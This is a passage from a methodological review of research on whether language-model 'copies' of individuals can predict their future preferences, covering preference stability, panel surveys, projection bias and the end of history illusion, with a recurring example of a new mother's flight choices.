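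Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this idea to compare two accounts of how adults hold opinions. In the *active updating* account, people start from their previous answer, and whatever has happened since moves it for good. In the *settled dispositions* account, each person has a fixed baseline, U, formed early in life, and events push their answers away from it only for a while. With vₜ for the influences at time t, the two accounts are

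active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Their data came from the General Social Survey, in which the same people answered the same questions three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. For each of 183 questions, they estimated how much weight to give the first and second answers when predicting the third. The second answer should get nearly all the weight if people update their views, but the first should be just as useful if their views are settled. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs.

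A year later, the same two sociologists tried a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted the settled dispositions and active updating accounts separately to each question in each group of respondents, 536 combinations in all. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of combinations and active updating in 16%, with neither clearly better in the rest. Support for settled dispositions was strongest for attitudes to civil liberties, gender roles and trust in other people, where that account fitted better in 86% to 91% of cases.

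This is good news for a copy that answers questions about such attitudes, because most of the disagreement between an old snapshot and a new answer is noise that newer records would not remove. If the woman's views on free speech are settled, the average of her old and new answers predicts her next one better than the new answer alone.

The exceptions are closer to an assistant's work, which is mostly arranging things people do. Only three questions favoured active updating in every group: whether people read a newspaper, whether they had a gun at home, and how often they went to a bar. Signs of updating also appeared in half of the cases about religious behaviour, such as going to church, and in 41% of those about socialising. Vaisey and Kiley point out that a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. A new job or a child also lasts, and so do the habits that depend on it.

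Their method can detect that some people have changed for good, but it cannot measure how many. A small group could change completely while opinion on the question still looked settled overall. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) used simulated surveys to estimate how many people could have changed, and by how much, given the observed answers. They urge caution in drawing conclusions about individuals from such data. Four years is also a short time to look for change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six longer-running surveys and found that attitudes and values change for good during adulthood, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

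A low rate of change in the population is therefore only weak evidence that any one owner's preferences will stay the same. Kiley and Vaisey found somewhat more lasting change among younger adults, and Anusic and Schimmack found that stability rises with age. In ten years of British election surveys described by the Migration Policy Centre, some people were more prone than others to change their minds about immigration and other major issues, partly because of lasting psychological differences. The woman has just had a child and changed jobs, so a ρ estimated from everyone her age may be too high for her.

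### Risky choices and hard choices

For some preferences, noise reduces a perfect copy's accuracy more than drift does. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk appetite, taken repeatedly from 579,114 respondents. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, others were questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and the rest were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

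| Type of measure | Reliability (R) | Perfect snapshot on the first day (√R) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| How often people take risks | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Choices in a task | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All three types showed some change over the years alongside long-term stability. The tasks differed from the other two types mainly in being noisier from the start. Even before any time had passed, a perfect copy's choices in the tasks would have a correlation of only 0.50 with people's own choices.

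Some of that noise may come from the tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task can override people's ordinary tendencies, and that some tasks also measure skill with numbers. So a person's real appetite for risk could be steadier than 0.25 implies. Measures that combined several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions, which suggests a copy will predict the pattern of someone's choices over a year better than it predicts any one choice. Smoking, a repeated habit that people can easily report, had a reliability of 0.91.

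The different measures were also only weakly correlated. Self-rated willingness to take risks had an average correlation of 0.15 with choices in the tasks and 0.06 with how often people took risks. Bagaïni and colleagues found little sign that low reliability was the main cause. An interview in which a person describes herself as bold therefore gives her copy little information about how she will invest her savings, now or in five years.

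People's moral choices can change within days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each participant had up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis of the larger of the two studies covered 52 people.

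Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided people. A perfect copy that always gave the person's usual choice would therefore be wrong about one time in eight on the divisive pairs, even within the same fortnight. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

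People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact about the patients, and used the weights to score both patients in a pair. People wavered more when the two scores were close. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may have no firm preference for a copy to predict.

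This matters for anyone who builds a copy from a single session. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate predictive model to each session and compared the models' choices over every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% to 83% of pairs, depending on the type of model. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 choices are too few to determine a model precisely. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed fixed rules, the models still agreed only 89% of the time. The remaining gap of 7 to 9 points probably comes from people deciding differently on different days. By comparison, models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73% to 78% of pairs.

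### Thirteen weeks of planned events

Unlike these studies, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tracked everyday preferences through events that might change them, to build a realistic test of whether language models notice when a user's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 preferences about things such as food, daily routines, planning and risk on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again. The published dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

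Li and colleagues counted an event as having changed someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 past or ongoing events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved shifted by 3.6 points on average, enough to turn a mild liking into a clear dislike.

The figure depends heavily on the three-point threshold:

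| Smallest move that counts | Events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Three points is a sensible threshold for finding large changes, but the data don't establish it as the boundary between noise and real change. The figure also counts events rather than preferences. In the events that qualified, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved that much, so these large moves make up about 8% of all the ratings tied to the 470 events.

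The participants were an unusual group. All but one or two were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Young adults' attitudes change more than older people's, so the rate may be too high for the population as a whole. It is probably also too high for preferences in general, because the participants picked the six preferences they expected the event to affect. On the other hand, plans for the next fortnight leave out redundancies, illnesses and most other surprises that change what people want, and the study provides little evidence about how preferences change after the birth of a child.

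Noise is the bigger problem. Suppose each rating independently has some chance of moving three points or more within two weeks for no real reason. If that chance is 5%, about 3% of events will meet the definition by luck. If it is 10%, about 11% will, and at 13% noise alone produces the whole 17.5%. Li and colleagues do not report how often ratings move that far when nothing has happened.

Independent noise at the 13% level would move an average of 2.2 ratings in the events that qualified, but the actual average was 2.6, which counts against pure chance. Something was shifting several ratings at once. It may have been the event, but a bad mood or a careless participant would have the same effect.

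The data could provide a better test, with the cancelled or postponed events that Li and colleagues left out serving as a comparison group. If the six ratings changed just as often when the event did not take place, the event was not the cause. The 52 preferences that people rated in every survey could show how much ratings change in an ordinary fortnight.

There is also reason to doubt that most of the shifts lasted. Someone who does one new thing every two weeks, with a 17.5% chance of a shift each time, would have four or five shifts a year. If all of them were permanent, few of that person's tastes would stay the same for long. That is hard to reconcile with the General Social Survey, where most changed answers did not stay changed, although its questions are mainly about attitudes. The 17.5% figure compares one rating before the event with one after it, which cannot distinguish a lasting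 change from a temporary one. Participants rated the same preferences again in later surveys, so the dataset already contains the third rating needed to tell them apart.

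## Copies tested against the same people's later answers

Researchers can measure how quickly a copy goes out of date by building it from records that stop on one date and scoring it on the same person's later answers. With long-running surveys, they can do this without waiting, because the surveys already hold years of answers from the same people. Few researchers have used them this way. In several studies that used these surveys, the copy's records came from the same period as the answers it had to predict.

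### A Dutch panel with records that stop in 2023

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households year after year. The panel repeats core questionnaires on lasting subjects such as health, work, religion and politics, and also runs one-off questionnaires on single topics. The researchers built a copy of each person from 34 background facts and the person's answers from before 2023, then used it to predict that person's answers from 2023 onwards. They ran two tests with 500 people each. In one, the copies were given earlier one-off answers and predicted core answers. In the other, they were given each person's most recent core answers and predicted one-off answers.

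The table shows how often the copies picked exactly the option the person picked.

| What the copy saw | Core questions, GPT-5.4 | Core questions, Gemini 3 Flash | One-off questions, GPT-5.4 | One-off questions, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not run | 44.5% | not run |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| Background and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
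| The same, plus the most relevant past answers | 53.1% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 46.2% |

With GPT-5.4, all the information the copy had about a person added 5.3 points on core questions, and more than half of that gain came from background facts such as age and household composition. On one-off questions, the largest gain was one point. The copies did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people who give common answers, so much of their accuracy probably comes from predicting the typical answer.

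None of these figures shows how much the passage of time reduced the copies' accuracy. The past answers came from various years before 2023, and Jia and colleagues do not report whether copies with older records did worse.

The panel could have supplied a much more informative comparison, because the same people had answered the same core questionnaires in earlier years. The researchers withheld those answers from the copies and did not use them as a baseline either. They explain that they left out baselines such as the most common answer because these would require the answers that the copies were supposed to predict. That reason doesn't apply to the carry-forward baseline, which needs only the person's previous answer. If the Dutch respondents repeated even 60% of their earlier core answers, reusing those answers would have been more accurate than every copy in the study.

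### Long surveys, but no forecast

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used COVID-Dynamic, a study that questioned Americans in 16 rounds between April 2020 and January 2021. Each copy received the person's demographic details from the first round and some of their answers from the same round it had to predict, so no time passed between the answers it was given and those it predicted. In the August 2020 round, accuracy was mostly between 75% and 80%, but only for copies with fresh records.

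The researchers also tested whether the copies took account of the date. For the August round, they left the date out, gave the correct one, or moved it into the past or future. In some versions, they replaced COVID-19 with an invented "BEIGUO pandemic". For three of the four models, accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse when the prompt contained the invented pandemic or a past date. In a further check across all 16 rounds, adding the correct date and a summary of the pandemic at that time did not consistently improve accuracy. The models could usually state the date they had been given, so they had not overlooked it.

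Dates might still help an old copy. The copies in this study already had the person's answers about the pandemic and the protests from the same round, so the date could add little. A copy with records from April 2020 might have gained more from the date when answering for January 2021, but the study did not include one.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built copies from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984. They used only the 2023 wave, so their best accuracy, 78.8%, was also measured on copies with up-to-date records.

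Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, followed people over time using 15 waves of the British survey Understanding Society. Their system, LifeMem, creates copies of 100 people and gives each copy that person's life events wave by wave. For each question, it retrieves the five most relevant events, with a preference for recent ones. After each wave, it also retrains a small add-on module for each person. The copies then answer questions that the survey repeats in every wave.

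The researchers compared the pattern of changes in the copies' answers from one wave to the next with the pattern among real people, scoring a perfect match as zero. LifeMem scored 0.31 to 0.34 with three small language models, and copies with a fixed demographic profile scored 0.35 to 0.39. For one of the three models, the difference could be due to chance.

However, the measure compares whole populations. If ten people out of 100 turn against a policy, a simulation in which a different ten turn against it gets a perfect score. Random answers can also look like changes of opinion. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated survey respondents from demographic profiles and tried common ways to vary their answers more. When one model used these methods, a simulated survey repeated after ten days showed about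 twice as much change of opinion as the real one.

LifeMem's results are also weak evidence that knowing someone's life events helps. The closest comparison is between two simpler systems without the retrained module, one that fetched relevant events from the person's life and one that used random events. Relevant events gave slightly better scores with two of the language models (0.36 against 0.38, and 0.34 against 0.35, where lower is better) and a clearly worse score with the third model (0.47 against 0.39).

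### Predicting a change of mind

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, tested changes of opinion directly, but with imagined events. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules on what can be built where). A questionnaire asked for each person's current opinion and then how a new condition would affect it. For instance, one question asked people to suppose that camera footage was kept for only two days and checked only after problems. Language models read the interviews and predicted the answers.

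| | Current beliefs | Opinions under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The bottom row comes from only 13 people. The scoring for new conditions was also generous, counting a prediction as correct if it fell within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. Even so, the best system trailed people's own consistency by 17 points for new conditions, compared with 7 points for current beliefs.

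Longer interviews did not close the gap. Using the full interview instead of its first five answers raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, though that estimate is uncertain, and changed accuracy on new conditions by less than one point. The interviews did contain useful information. GPT-4o's accuracy on new conditions fell from 63% to 39% when it was given someone else's interview on the same topic. A few revealing remarks apparently provided most of that information.

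Li, Mo and colleagues also separated two parts of the task, predicting whether an opinion would move and predicting which way. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether an opinion would move only 49.4% of the time. Where both the person and the model did move, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. The benchmark combines the two into one score:

0.3 × 49.4% + 0.7 × 88.9% ≈ 77%

The 77% looks good because the formula gives most of the weight to direction. On the other part, a model could have scored at least 50% by always predicting the more common outcome, whether that was "it will move" or "it won't". Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, scored only 33%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the researchers report that failing to detect change was the main error across the systems they tested, including newer ones.

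An assistant's more serious weakness is that it has trouble detecting when a person's preferences have changed. If someone told the woman's assistant that her taste in flights had changed since the baby, it could easily guess that she now prefers early ones.

However, this study did not track people's opinions over time. People predicted what they would think, and someone who says a two-day limit would make them support cameras may not change their mind once a city adopts such a limit.

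### Separating a poor match from a changed preference

When the later question differs from anything the person answered before, a wrong prediction has at least two possible explanations. The copy may never have captured the person's view, or it may have captured a view the person has since dropped. In the formula for how a copy's accuracy declines, a single later score gives only the product of the initial match and the stability of preferences. An initial match of 0.60 with stability of 0.80 gives 0.48, and so does a match of 0.50 with stability of 0.96. The first copy mainly needs newer records, while the second needs better ones.

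In the Dutch results, the copies' answers differed most from the overall distribution of human answers on personality and on social integration and leisure. Personality changes slowly, so old records are unlikely to explain the difference there. Socialising is one of the areas where Vaisey and Kiley found more signs of lasting change, so old records might explain part of the difference there, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether they do.

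A test that separates the two explanations would have these parts:

1. The same people answer the same question at two dates.
2. The researchers build each copy from records up to the first date, once with the person's first answer included and once without it.
3. They score the copy that lacks the first answer at both dates. Its score at the first date measures the match, and the drop by the second date measures the effect of time.
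4. They compare both versions with the carry-forward baseline at the second date.
5. They report separate scores for people whose answers changed and people whose answers stayed the same.

The separate scores matter because the carry-forward baseline is right about everyone except the people who changed their answers. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 200 of them switch. Carrying the old answers forward scores 80%. Suppose also that a copy predicts a switch for 100 people and keeps the old answer for the rest. If 60 of those 100 switched, the copy gains 60 correct answers and loses 40, so it scores 82%. If only 40 switched, it scores 78%. On a yes-or-no question, a copy beats the baseline only when more than half of the switches it predicts happen.

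A score for only the people who changed their answers would be misleading by itself. Guessing by coin toss would get about half of them right, while the carry-forward baseline would get none, but the coin toss would also get about half of everyone else wrong. Some of the 200 will have changed their answers only because of measurement noise, so the researchers would need a third answer from each of them to see which changes lasted.

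Part of this comparison can already be made over a few weeks, because test-retest agreement is the score of the carry-forward baseline, which predicts that people will repeat their old answers. On the General Social Survey, the old answers scored about seven points higher than the best prompted copy. For the *Twin-2K-500* copies, the gap was about ten points, based on the figures in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Little real change happens within weeks, but a recent answer to the same question is still a better choice than a copy that lacks it.

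### Finance chiefs, quarter by quarter

No study appears to have run the whole test, but *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) comes closest. Every quarter, Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks survey chief financial officers, asking them to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For 6,075 answers given between 2002 and 2025, the researchers had GPT-5.4 play the officer who gave the answer. The model received a description of the company and up to 12 of the officer's earlier ratings. It could also search the web, but was told to use nothing dated after the survey went out.

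The earlier ratings were the most useful input. In a comparison using 3,594 answers, copies without them accounted for about 10% of the variation in officers' ratings, even with the company profile and web search. Earlier ratings alone accounted for 31%, and all the information together accounted for 38%.

A copy could achieve this by repeating the officer's last rating, so Graham and colleagues took 1,980 cases in which the officer had also answered the previous quarter. They predicted the new rating from the copy's forecast and the last rating together, and the best-fitting equation was

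new rating ≈ constant + 0.52 × copy's forecast + 0.22 × last rating

The copy's forecast added information beyond the last rating. It still helped after the researchers removed each company's average rating and any change that all officers shared in a given quarter, though its weight fell to 0.29. The results were similar for officers' optimism about their own companies. For expected revenue growth, the copy's contribution in these consecutive-quarter cases could have been due to chance.

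This is the best evidence so far that a copy can add information beyond a person's last answer, but the last answer is a weak baseline. A single rating is noisy, while the copy had as many as 12 ratings and their average. Averaging old ratings might beat the latest one without any language model. Removing each company's average partly solves this problem, but it also puts the last rating at a disadvantage, because that rating is part of the average. The main results also include no separate score for officers who changed their minds.

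Optimism about the economy probably also suits a language model because it follows public news, such as reports of a recession, which the model can access. The model would have no information about the woman's baby unless someone had recorded it somewhere the model could access.

The table compares the studies with the test set out above.

| Study | Did the records end before the answer? | Did it compare the copy with the old answer? | Did it score people who changed separately? |
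|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* | No, same round | No | No |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | No, same wave | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No, events up to the same wave | No | No, only the overall pattern |
| Li, Mo and colleagues | No, imagined changes | No | Partly |
| Graham and colleagues | Yes, apart from public news | Yes, in an equation with the copy | No |

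Filling these gaps does not require a new survey, because the Dutch and British panels already contain repeated questions, earlier answers and enough waves to check whether a change lasted.

### Why past records cannot settle what someone will want

Even a copy that passed this test would be wrong about some people. In their first-quarter survey of 2020, Graham and colleagues told the model to ignore anything after 14 February. Its forecasts showed no fall in optimism, and neither did the officers' answers, because hardly any of them expected the pandemic's effects. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had not used its knowledge of later events. Those effects are also an example of a change that earlier records could not have revealed.

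Events in one person's life can also make a copy's predictions wrong. Suppose two women have identical records up to today, and one has a child next year while the other does not. A copy built from those records must make the same prediction for both. If they later want different flights, it will be wrong about at least one of them, however good the model is.

This puts a limit on accuracy. For a given set of records r, the best single prediction is whichever later answer y is most common among people with those records, so

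highest possible accuracy = the average, over all records, of the largest P(y | r)

where P(y | r) is the probability of a later answer given the records. Take 100 women with the same records, all of whom prefer late flights today. Over the next two years 30 of them have a child, and 80% of those come to prefer early flights. Of the other 70, only 10% do. In total, 31 women now want early flights and 69 want late ones. The best a copy can do is predict late flights for everyone and be right 69% of the time.

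### What other people's histories can add

A defender of copies can reply that a copy could also draw on other people's records. Data on thousands of people who have already had children, changed jobs or retired could show what usually happens next. Such data would provide figures like the 30%, 80% and 10% in the example. With those figures, a copy could predict a change before its owner showed any sign of it, which the carry-forward baseline can't do.

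The reply is sound in principle, but current language models may lack good knowledge of these typical paths. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measured a model's general knowledge by how many people's data a conventional statistical model would need to predict equally well. In a large US household survey from 2021, this knowledge was equivalent to about 600 people's data for predicting who owned a home, but only about 20 for predicting hourly wages. Both tasks concern differences between people in one year, which are easier to learn from text than the order in which one person's preferences change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to estimate how a country's population would answer survey questions in different years, and found that the estimates were accurate across places but unreliable over time.

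Training a model on many people's answers over time might fix this. LifeMem trains each person's module only on that person's own events, so it can't use what followed a birth in one participant's life to predict what will follow a birth in another's. A model trained on everyone's histories would still depend on the future resembling the past. For example, no survey finished before 2020 could have shown how people's habits change in a pandemic.

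Other people's histories can't raise the 69% limit in the example either, because they don't show which 30 of the 100 women will have a child. Once the copy has data on each birth, it can predict early flights for the 30 mothers and late flights for the other 70 women. Its predictions are then correct for 24 of the mothers and 63 of the others, or 87% in all.

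## Whether the person, a relative or a model predicts best

A copy that makes mistakes can still be worth using, but only if it predicts better than the alternatives. The most obvious alternative is to ask the person. The woman with the travel assistant may predict which flights she will want in two years better than her copy can, because someone who is expecting a child usually knows before her assistant does. If she can't answer, someone close to her may have to answer for her.

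### Right about the direction, wrong about the distance

A *self-forecast* is a person's own prediction of what they will later prefer. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that self-forecasts go wrong in a regular way. People usually know which way their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. The three economists call this *projection bias*, and their formula for it is

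predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility here means how much someone values an option, and a state is anything that affects their tastes, such as hunger, illness or having a child. If α is 0, the forecast is correct. If α is 1, the person expects to keep wanting exactly what they want today, so their forecast is no better than a record of their current preferences.

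Suppose the woman is pregnant, rates flights out of 10, and has an α of 0.4.

| | Her liking today | Her real liking after the birth | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late flight | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 |
| Early flight | 3 | 6 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 |

She correctly expects to like late flights less and early flights more, but still predicts that she will prefer the late one. With these numbers, she picks the wrong flight whenever α is above about 0.29.

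Loewenstein and his co-authors illustrate the bias with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some workers chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Delivery was also due at one of those two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

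| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

Suppose the choices workers made in the same state as at delivery (78% when hungry and 26% after lunch) reflect what they really want. Workers choosing after lunch for a hungry afternoon should then have reached 78%, but they reached 56%. They fell short by 22 of the 52 points between the two figures, which implies an α of about 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.31 for hungry workers choosing for after lunch. These estimates are rough because the formula describes how much people like something, not how many choose it. Lack of experience can't explain the error, because the workers had been hungry in the afternoon many times before.

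The bias also appears when people spend their own money. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimated that the probability of a customer returning a cold-weather item rises by 3.95% when the temperature on the order date is 30°F lower. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* used more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel drives depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase.

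This matters for any copy that learns from purchases. If the woman ordered a heavy coat on the coldest day of the year, her records make her look keener on heavy coats than she usually is. Records of what she returned or never wore would help correct that.

### The end of history illusion

If people underestimate how much their tastes will change, they should expect less change than they remember. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) tested this in *The End of History Illusion* with more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. In their main personality study, some people answered a questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. The researchers found the same pattern for values and for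 favourites, such as a type of music, a hobby or a best friend.

This design compares forecasts with memories, and the memories could be wrong, so Quoidbach and colleagues checked their results against a separate survey that had measured 3,808 Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. On an agreement score where 1 means no change, the result was 0.52 for real change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People seemed to remember change accurately but predict too little of it.

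However, measurement noise also lowers the 0.52. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for noise would raise the score to 0.52 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65, the same as the prediction. The predictions are noisy too, so this doesn't prove they were right, but it does make the gap weaker evidence of an illusion.

*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose a man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points over ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. He could end up at 35 or 65, so his best single prediction is 50, which makes him appear to expect no change. People who reanalysed some of the released data with this in mind reported that most of the illusion disappeared.

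The objection also applies to the favourites. If someone thinks their favourite music has a 40% chance of changing in ten years, "the same" is still their best single answer. If a thousand people reasoned this way and were right about the odds, they would all predict no change, and about 400 would later report one.

One of the follow-up studies largely avoids this problem. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" in the last ten years, or would change in the next ten. People could answer without naming a direction, and they still expected less change than they remembered. The study doesn't show whether they remembered correctly.

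The researchers also tried to show that the illusion costs people money. On average, participants said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 for a concert this week by their favourite band from ten years ago. Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the comparison is unfair. People know what became of their old favourite, and may have disliked its later albums or already seen it play several times.

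For a proxy, the statistical objection matters more than whether the illusion exists. Repeating the woman's current preference can be the best single prediction even when there is a good chance it will change. She or her copy would be making a mistake only if they treated that prediction as certain and so booked three years of late flights that she can't cancel.

### Forecasts checked against what happened

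The direct way to test self-forecasts is to ask the same people again later. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Both groups predicted how their personality and values would change, and the graduating students also predicted their scores on a general knowledge quiz.

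On average, the students changed more than they had predicted, by a fairly large margin (0.72 standard deviations). They also remembered less change than had occurred, which counts against the idea that people's memories exaggerate how much they have changed.

Noise may again account for part of this. The only measure on which the students did not underestimate their change was the more reliable of the two personality questionnaires, which had a two-week test-retest correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the other. Even if nobody had changed, noise would have produced an average apparent change of about 0.5 standard deviations on the less reliable questionnaire and about 0.3 on the more reliable one.

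Molouki and colleagues also found that most students expected to improve, but only about half did. In the one-year study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and their scores fell by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 and gained 13.1. Some of the falls will have been noise, since students who happened to answer too high the first time were likely to score lower the next, but that doesn't explain why so few expected a decline.

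*Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) covers a much longer period, with 2,390 American adults surveyed three times over about 18 years. In the second survey, people rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years' time. Judged against their ratings in the third survey, about nine years later, 36% of people had expected too little change, 26% had expected too much, and 38% were accurate.

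Their published correlations also show how the forecasts compare with the carry-forward baseline.

| What predicts the rating in the third survey | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The person's rating about nine years earlier | 0.52 |
| The person's rating about 18 years earlier | 0.45 |
| The person's own forecast, made about nine years earlier | 0.36 |

People's forecasts predicted their later satisfaction less well than the satisfaction rating they gave on the same day, or even one they had given nine years earlier. The same-day rating alone accounted for 27.0% of the variation in later answers, and adding the forecast raised this to only 27.4%.

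This is partly because younger adults expected their lives to improve and older adults expected theirs to get worse, while average satisfaction stayed about the same in every age group. Adjusting for age narrows the gap but doesn't close it, leaving values of about 0.51 for the current rating and 0.40 for the forecast.

A copy might also beat these forecasts. If it matched people's satisfaction ratings as well as the best prompted copies match their General Social Survey answers, and the ratings were about as reliable as those answers, its correlation with the later rating would be about 0.44. That is higher than the correlation for people's own forecasts but lower than for their earlier ratings. However, life satisfaction is not a preference, and Harris and Busseri asked people for a general forecast, not a forecast of how a particular event would affect them.

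The survey behind *HorizonBench* could provide a closer test. When participants joined, they also predicted how they would rate their everyday preferences in each later survey, and they later updated these predictions. When a rating differed from the prediction by at least two points, they could explain why. Li and colleagues point out that these data allow a direct test of projection bias, which would make the predictions change less over time than the actual ratings. They released the predictions without reporting their accuracy, and nobody else appears to have published an analysis.

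Such an analysis would have to allow for noise, because random changes in ratings will make even an unbiased forecast look too flat. One solution is to group people who planned similar events, such as starting an exercise class, and compare the average change they predicted with the average change that followed, since random changes largely cancel out in an average. If projection bias is at work, the average predicted change should be in the right direction but too small.

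Until someone does this, the evidence suggests asking people about events in their lives and relying less on what they say about how those events will affect their preferences. The woman knows she is having a baby, which her copy may not know. She is less reliable at predicting how much the baby will change what she wants, and the histories of other parents may be a better guide.

### How a copy can inherit the bias

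A copy built from someone's own words can pick up their projection bias. If the pregnant woman tells an interviewer that she will still take late flights after the birth, a faithful copy of her views will predict the same. A longer interview or a better model would only make the copy reproduce her mistake more precisely.

The wording of the question may therefore matter a lot. If the assistant asks the copy which flight the woman prefers, it gets her taste today. If it asks which flight she will prefer after the birth, it may get the forecast she would make herself. It could instead ask the underlying model how the travel habits of people like her usually change when they have a child. That answer would draw on other people's experience and would not depend on her present state in the same way. These are inferences from how copies work, and measuring the effect would take an experiment.

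Some tests of copies would miss this problem. In *HugAgent*, the correct answers were people's own predictions, so a model could get a perfect score by reproducing their projection bias. Asking people whether they recognise themselves in a copy's answers, as in the behaviourist reading that Annoni and colleagues describe, has a similar weakness. If a copy correctly predicted that the pregnant woman will want the early flight, she might reject the prediction because it doesn't sound like her.

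### Predicting for somebody else

A relative's prediction can contain a similar mistake. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had just been given a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups got the direction of the difference right but underestimated its size by almost half, which gives an α of about 0.45 in the formula.

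A patient and a healthy relative can differ much more in their judgments than people with and without a mug do. In one study, healthy people estimated that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. People waiting for a kidney transplant made the same kind of error about themselves. A year later, those who had received a kidney rated their lives lower than they had predicted, and those who had not received one rated theirs higher. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute much of this to people underestimating how well they adapt. They cite research in which healthy people's estimates moved closer to patients' own after they had thought carefully about adaptation. A relative could easily be asked to do the same.

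Relatives may also assume that the patient is still the person they have always known. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others. But in long-running surveys of 166,971 people, average personality scores changed about as much with age as life satisfaction, health and income did, and often more. The respondents were asked about people in general, so their answers show only what a relative is likely to believe before thinking about the particular patient.

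### Patients who can no longer speak

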